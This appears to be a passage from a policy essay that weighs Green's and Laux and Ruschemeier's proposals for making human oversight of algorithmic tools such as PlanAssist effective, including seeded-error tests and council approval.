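Green would move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public or its elected representatives would then have to approve the plan. For PlanAssist, this would mean publishing the results of seeded-error tests or blind re-assessments before the national rollout.

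Green may be too pessimistic about reviewers, since Allegheny County's call workers corrected many scores that were too low. An imperfect check may also be good enough if officers make fewer mistakes with the tool than they did before. But both points depend on the particular tool and office, which strengthens the case for asking for evidence first.

Laux and Ruschemeier would keep human oversight and make the duty stricter. They want the technical standards that accompany the AI Act to refer to the latest research on automation bias, and providers to take measures that actually reduce it. Like Green, they would require evidence about how reviewers behave. Green would have the public see that evidence and vote on it before the agency starts using the tool, whereas relying on standards leaves much of the work to technical experts.

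Laux and Ruschemeier also suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate some human error to keep decisions with people. On this view, an officer who can explain a refusal and change their mind is valuable beyond the errors they catch. That is a good reason to keep a person in charge of the decision, but a weaker one for not measuring how many errors they catch, because a neighbour whose kitchen loses daylight is helped little by knowing that a human missed the mistake.

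Green's remedy could fail in the same way as the reviews he criticises. Kingsland's elected council approved ChatGPT's ordinance 3–0, and councillors could approve a report on an AI tool just as easily without looking for its faults. They would need a short list of figures to ask for, such as the number of seeded errors, the share that officers caught and the number of wrong approvals among them. Councils don't have to use PlanAssist, so councillors in England could ask for those figures before agreeing to adopt it, without a change in the law.
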